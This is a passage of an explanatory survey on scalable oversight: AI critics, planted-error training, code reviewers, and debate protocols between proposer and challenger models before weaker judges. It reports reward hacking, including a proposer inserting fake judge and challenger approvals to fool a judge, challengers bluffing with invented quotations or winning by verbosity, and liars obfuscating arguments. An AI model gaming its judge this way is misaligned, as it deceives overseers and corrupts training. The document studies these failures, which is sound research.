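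The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Experts graded the proofs. These results came from a large search that kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Because the results reflect the whole system, they do not isolate the effect of meta-verification.

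Later work has adapted the idea. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies it to images: when the verifier rejects an image, it must explain why, and a separate model judges whether the fault is really there. *LeanPRM* (2026), whose training data draws on the proof-checking language Lean, uses labels for the individual steps of a proof instead. If a proof contains an error, the main part of the verifier's reward is

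(share of correct steps it labels correct) × (share of wrong steps it labels wrong).

A verifier can be scored by multiplying the share of correct steps it labels as correct by the share of wrong steps it labels as wrong. Suppose two of a proof's ten steps are wrong. Labelling every step as wrong scores 0 because the first share is 0, and labelling every step as correct scores 0 because the second share is 0. A verifier that catches one of the two errors and wrongly flags two of the eight correct steps scores 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. This scoring removes the incentive to object to everything without needing a second model to read the objections, but somebody has to supply the correct label for each step.

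### Planting the errors

A developer who plants an error in a piece of work knows where it is and can easily check whether a challenger found it. OpenAI researchers used planted errors in some of the earliest work on AI challengers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating criticisms that people had written, without reinforcement learning. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

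That figure could be misleading, because people might have accepted false criticisms. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some of the human writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers judged 71% of the other criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not, so the help led to little or no increase in the share of invalid criticisms. The study also found signs that models could sometimes detect a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

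McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train a challenger called CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also supposed to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward.

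The planted bugs made the ranking far more reliable. Without a known bug to look for, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. But a planted bug can confirm only one of a critique's claims, so the reward for the rest of the critique still depended on a contractor's judgment.

On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's own critiques equally often. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. But CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many bugs.

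McAleese and colleagues found that the critics that caught more bugs also tended to invent more. They could adjust the balance without retraining, by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + k × number of passages criticized.

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. The researchers did not know which value of k would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each value.

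CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the example again with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated such examples similarly poorly only 6% of the time. On hard competition programs, however, CriticGPT did not significantly help people pick the working program from a pair.

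Having people plant bugs is slow, and their bugs may differ from the ones models make. *SPC* (self-play critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to plant the errors. The two models start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The saboteur, or "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution to contain an error, and the challenger has to recognize the error. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Correct steps are mixed in, so a challenger that calls every step wrong also loses points.

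The saboteur could cheat by making harmless changes that the challenger would be wrong to flag. To prevent this, another model tries to finish the solution several times each from the original step and the altered one. The change counts as an error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never does. This test needs an answer key but no judgment of the step itself. It excludes mistakes that a good solver would notice and recover from, so the challenger practises mainly on mistakes that lead to wrong answers.

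After two rounds, the challenger's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled mathematical steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. On a second benchmark, PRM800K, the first round raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 74% to 86% but lowered the share of correct steps it recognized from 68% to 59%. The second round brought the two shares closer together, at 77% and 75%. The challenger also helped other models by making them redo any step it rejected, which raised the share of a set of 500 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved from 78% to 83%.

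The two sides had to be well matched for training to help. After the first round, the saboteur fooled the new challenger only 13% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues then matched the saboteur against the original challenger, which it fooled 33% of the time, and used those games to train the final version. A challenger that nearly always wins has little left to learn and may overfit to its opponent's patterns.

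### From CriticGPT to a working code reviewer

The code reviewer that OpenAI later put into daily use can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these abilities helped the reviewer find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

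Its developers chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Somebody has to check every comment, including the right ones, which raises the false-alarm threshold. In the earlier example of a five-hour bug and a ten-minute false alarm, spending ten minutes to check each comment raises the threshold from about 3% to about 6%. A trivial comment may not be worth making even when it is certainly right, because it saves almost no time.

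Trębacz and colleagues argue that training requires a different code reviewer from the one that best serves programmers. A checker that supplies training rewards should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also use extra information about what the task required, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended. The researchers warn that a single model used for both jobs could fail at both.

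Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is useful feedback from real work, but it tests the comments less strictly than a validator does. A programmer may ignore a real bug or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Where checking fails

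A validator can miss the errors that the challenger is supposed to find. For example, it might test the leap-year function by comparing its answers with those of a reference program that also omits the rule about century years. A challenger that names 1900 is right, but the two programs agree, so the challenger earns 0. Training then makes it less likely to raise the objection again.

*RLAC*'s programming experiments had some of this trouble, because their validator relied on a simulated solution and the dataset contained noisy and incomplete tests. The method still improved the proposer, whereas a reward model trained on data from the same source lowered one version's score on a standard benchmark from 91.5 to 89.0. But the method can tolerate only so much error. When the researchers replaced the biography validator's findings with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below the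 untrained model's 61.9%.

For proofs, the validator is itself a language model, and *AdvancedMathBench* recently measured how well such models check them. Kong and colleagues collected 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts mark the errors. They asked leading models to judge each proof and explain the verdict. In the last column below, a rejection counts only if the explanation also agreed well enough with the experts'.

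| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best of these models gave a sound reason for rejecting only a little over half of the invalid proofs. The gap between the last two columns represents badly explained rejections, which would all have earned a reward based on the verdict alone. Meta-verification addresses this problem. Kong and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by favouring proofs on which an AI verifier gave inconsistent verdicts. The benchmark dates from July 2026, before the models released that autumn.

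GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Although it was good at writing proofs, it missed errors in other models' proofs, including kinds of error that it seldom made itself.

Checking a proof repeatedly helps. Kong and colleagues ran their own trained verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. But repeated checks can't catch an error that the model misses every time.

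OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledges that the work covered only errors a critic could locate in one spot, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer. It adds that some tasks are so complex that even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate the result. *RLAC*'s challenger has a similar limit, because it must turn each objection into one claim or test that the validator can settle. It may therefore miss a misleading emphasis in an essay that contains no false sentence, or unwanted behavior in a program that passes every test.

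If a developer doesn't reward such objections, the challenger has no reason to look for those errors. The alternative is to let a judge decide whether the objection is right, but then the challenger can also earn its reward by being persuasive.

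## Whether a challenger helps a judge decide correctly

A judge who settles an objection without a validator may know less or reason less well than the agents. In that case, a challenger helps only if the judge can tell a sound objection from one that is clever but wrong.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents on a game in which each challenges the other. Both agents see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave more true, useful information. The reward is constant-sum, but the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. After training, a user can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

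Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, he wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

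This debate covers very little of what anyone could say about holidays. Irving and colleagues argue that it can still be enough for the judge to decide correctly if both agents play well, because each will have attacked the other's weakest point. They compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

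A mathematical example shows how this could let a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can only test individual numbers, so Alice must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about 40 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

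In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing power who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with photographs that the two debaters could see and the judge could not. If the honest player pointed out a cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then there should have been more green above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

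"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two search programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and the honest agent won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer, the honest agent won only 74.4%.

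The argument also needs several conditions to hold:

- The judge must follow a correct refutation, even of something the judge already believes.
- The agents must be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't expose. Using two copies of one model helps with this.
- Their rewards must stay opposed, because agents that can both win might agree on a false story.
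- Training must produce strong play, and the agents must not forget how to expose lies once lies become rare.
- Refuting a single point must be enough to win. This is awkward when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, so debaters may have to state how confident they are in each one.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong. A challenger may not know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

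Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always say which could find a factor by trying different values of X. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides the ranges further, and almost every range that anyone checks contains no factor, as claimed.

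The liar can also insist that the honest debater's proof has an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is flawed but can't point to the flaw. Every step of the honest argument holds up when checked, and so does almost every step of the dishonest one.

In this example, an honest debater might overcome the problem by convincing the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Barnes and Christiano found no similar solution in their physics debates. A liar could support a false answer with a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being true, support that subclaim with another, and so on, without knowing which were false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. The PSPACE result avoids the problem by assuming that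 the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving the challenger a different job. Their challenger, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate goes roughly as follows:

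1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2–4 on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

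In the last round, Alice receives

d × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and d is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In earlier rounds, she earns rewards in a similar way by spotting inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

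Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives her an average reward of 0. Her only other reward is an initial one that depends on how well Bob's first estimate supports her answer, and Bob has rated the claim as false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't gain by disputing, using not much more computing power than she does. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

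The protocol may also reject a correct argument if it is unstable. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, and Bob gives each step an independent 95% chance, the conclusion has only about a 60% chance. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even when it is right, but a dishonest prover gains no advantage from instability. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

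The theorem also doesn't ensure that training will find these strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, and the agents ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or playing in ways that revealed nothing. The training started from models with only 1 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

### Debate compared with a single advocate

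Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The judge can often ask the consultant questions. In many experiments, the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

An unopposed agent can be equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study, language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

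Two studies found that an opponent helped most when the judge lacked information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, and model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the judge lacked the source article. When the agents could choose their own answers, a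 consultant was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, but debate made the judge much better at catching wrong choices.

### A challenger that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a weaker judge who can see the whole problem and solution. A proposer solves the problem, and a critic decides whether the solution is right. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge gives a verdict. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic. The proposer never has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in experiments that assign the consultant a side.

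The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The main measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. In the earlier example of 100 answers with ten errors, approving everything is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.47, while the thorough challenger is 89% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

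Debate improved macro-F1 for three of the five pairings of debaters and judges. The last two columns, based on transcript reviews, show how often the judge had worked out its own reasons when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
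| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains of the last two pairings are statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy improved and the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

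Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good at this as the judge working alone. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this difference alone did not predict which pairings would benefit.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. A critic's objection might name an input that makes the program fail, or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule, and a capable judge can work through either one. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings more often summarised the objection without checking it.

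In the successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would also match its score, and the developer could then use the critic's verdict directly. The transcripts suggest that these judges checked the critic's work instead of just copying its verdict. Checking would be most valuable against a misleading critic, but the experiment did not test this because its critics worked from prompts and gained nothing by misleading anyone.

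Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7.3–10.0 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same. This suggests that the judges didn't just become more suspicious, since they would then have rejected more right answers too. Macro-F1 alone can't rule that out, because a judge can score higher on it by dividing its verdicts more evenly, even if it is only guessing.

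Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. The critic's benefit doesn't seem to come from extra computation, since adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems.

Rebuttals brought no benefit, whereas in the 2018 theory each additional round lets the judge settle harder questions. One possible reason is that a failing input needs little further argument. A code-review example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows how rebuttals can help. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer cites a software library's documentation in its defense. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version, which it would not have known to do without the rebuttals.

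Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues also note that the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, which makes it hard to separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in ability.

### Human and model judges on factual claims

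In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims that a judge can't check by running a program. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

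The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which fits 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, or 41 and 39 correct answers from 80 people. The debate result had a p-value of .028, so a change at least this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect.

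This is reasonable evidence that the debates corrected more people than they misled. It is weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy, because the debate group started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve. The final difference between the groups was about nine percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 57.6% is a modest result.

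Judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate in a group before the final decision brought no further improvement.

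Model judges began with far more knowledge of the topics, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Model judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

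Of the changes with debate, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .05). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so its decline was not specific to debate.

In other tests, Carro and colleagues told the model judges to start from a true or false general belief about the topic. Among judges given the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Claude's results are consistent with Irving and colleagues' worry that a judge may cling to an existing belief. But the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so they may have been following instructions.

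### What the judge learns from an objection

The two 2026 studies gave their judges different kinds of evidence. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could agree, so an objection was itself a clue that the answer might be wrong. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each statement, so even true statements faced objections, and the judges could learn only from the arguments.

Neither arrangement quite matches the 2018 game, where the agents choose their own answers but their opposed rewards might tempt them to lie. Elasky and colleagues' agents could choose their answers but had no reward that might tempt them to lie, and one of Carro and colleagues' debaters always had to defend a falsehood.

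The tasks also differed in what a judge could verify. A judge can trace a program through a failing input, but has to rely on memory and plausibility to assess a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why people gained more than most of the models, which probably knew many of the facts already. It also fits the 2024 results. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge had all the information, but the critic could supply a step of reasoning that the judge had missed.

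The results are also harder to compare because Elasky and colleagues measured debate against consultancy, while Carro and colleagues' main figures compare the same judges before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. But they did not vary this gap in ability directly, and their results with human judges don't fit the suggestion well, since the gap was probably largest for those judges.

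Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate to assign rewards, a developer measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But measuring the critic's advantage requires known answers, which are missing on the tasks where a judge is needed most. A developer would have to test on similar tasks that have known answers, then assume that the result carries over and that the agents will behave the same way once training rewards them for winning.

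## Training a proposer and a challenger against each other before a judge

In most debate experiments, the agents are prompted to debate but not trained to win. Rewarding a challenger during training for persuading the judge may make its objections more accurate, or only more persuasive. The first attempt to train language models on such debates, in 2023, did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

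Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Two copies of the model defended assigned answers, one right and one wrong, and each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. After training, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often, and the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent learned to quote less and repeat itself more, and the judge's accuracy did not improve.

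The debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two advocates who never saw each other's arguments. It was also as accurate after one-round debates, which left no room for replies, as after two-round debates. In each debate, one debater had to defend the wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether this kind of training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested that in August 2026.

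### One training step

In their design, one model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. For a single mathematics problem, a training step goes as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The challenger reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, starting afresh each time.
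4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The challenger's reward is 1 − r.
5. The training algorithm makes the responses that earned more than their alternatives more likely.

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it earns a reward of 0.75 and the challenger earns 0.25. A single vote would give the whole reward to one side, while eight votes can distinguish a solution the judge narrowly favours from one it favours every time.

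Whether 0.25 is a good score depends on what other critiques of the same solution would have earned. The system therefore picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. Suppose it samples four critiques, and the proposer then gets 6, 6, 8 and 3 votes. The critiques earn 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.625, an average of 0.28. A typical training algorithm would make the fourth critique more likely and the others less likely. About half the examples in each batch train the model as a proposer, and the rest train it as a challenger.

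The researchers had an answer key, but in the debate runs they used it only to measure accuracy. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first response from the debate. They compare the challenger to a defense attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. The challenger may even lie, as long as the pressure improves the proposer's solutions.

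### Accuracy with and without a challenger

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and challenger, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and were split evenly between training and testing. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was assessing a model that was better at math than it was.

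| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with a challenger | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

The challenger closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the challenger raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

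Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell back as training continued, whereas with a challenger it levelled off near its highest point. The 72.6% figure therefore overstates how well the judge-only method would work in practice, since the researchers needed the answer key to find the peak. Without one, a developer could easily end up with a much worse model. Training with the challenger was slower, partly because half of it went into critiques.

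The transcripts show how the proposer fooled an unassisted judge. It learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a nonexistent challenger. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters left after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so that the order depended only on which of letters 1–7 remained, giving 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of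 the others are done. If k of letters 1–7 remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The proposer followed its mistake with a string of imagined approvals, including "Easy win" and a report that the challenger could find no flaw, and the judge accepted 128 as the answer.

A real challenger can direct the judge to the faulty step. In a problem about minimizing an expression, the proposer based its answer on a boundary value that the variables could not reach. In under 100 words, the challenger pointed out that a cubic equation has only one real root at that value, while the solution needed three positive roots. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer. Proposers trained against a challenger did not resort to impersonation, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

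### How well the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

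Take the earlier set of 100 answers, 90 of them right. A judge that accepts 81 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones scores

(81 × 8 − 2 × 9) / √(83 × 90 × 10 × 17) ≈ 0.56.

A judge that accepts every answer gets a coefficient of 0 by convention, although its accuracy is slightly higher (90% against 89%). The coefficient also drops if a challenger persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal judge hacking by either side.

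The coefficient fell steadily during training with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer with a challenger. The critiques therefore did more than make the judge suspicious of everything. Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain why the judge remained reliable, or why accuracy levelled off below that achieved with the answer key. Later versions of the proposer stopped improving against earlier challengers after about 40% of the training, and the challenger stopped improving at about 25%.

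They also tried a weaker judge that had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its evaluation, and could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge deteriorated fastest when it worked alone, more slowly when it had a critique to read, and most slowly when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. With rebuttals, the weak judge supported almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from rebuttals, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that removing them made no measurable difference to a judge's performance.

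In the debates before the weak judge, the challenger mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters. When it did have a valid objection, it was usually to a copying error. The proposer's rebuttals used the same style. Even so, having both sides led the judge back to the mathematics. In one debate, the challenger urged the judge to examine a derivative but named no error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and restated it, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

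### Stopping the challenger from winning by verbosity

All of these results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the challenger wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If every solution gets zero votes out of eight, right and wrong answers receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the right ones.

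This problem is well known in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces data and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from real examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the same risk for a model that makes music with people. If the discriminator improves too quickly, the model is left without a useful signal. Chen and colleagues' saboteur and challenger needed well-matched opponents for a similar reason.

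In a debate before a judge, the challenger has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive any attack. To offset this, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty that grew with any excess. The challenger could still reason privately at any length. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words the challenger became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

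Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that stops the challenger from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from making a subtle objection clear. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will by default lead the challenger to hack the judge unless developers restrain the players in some way, and they would like to find a less restrictive method.

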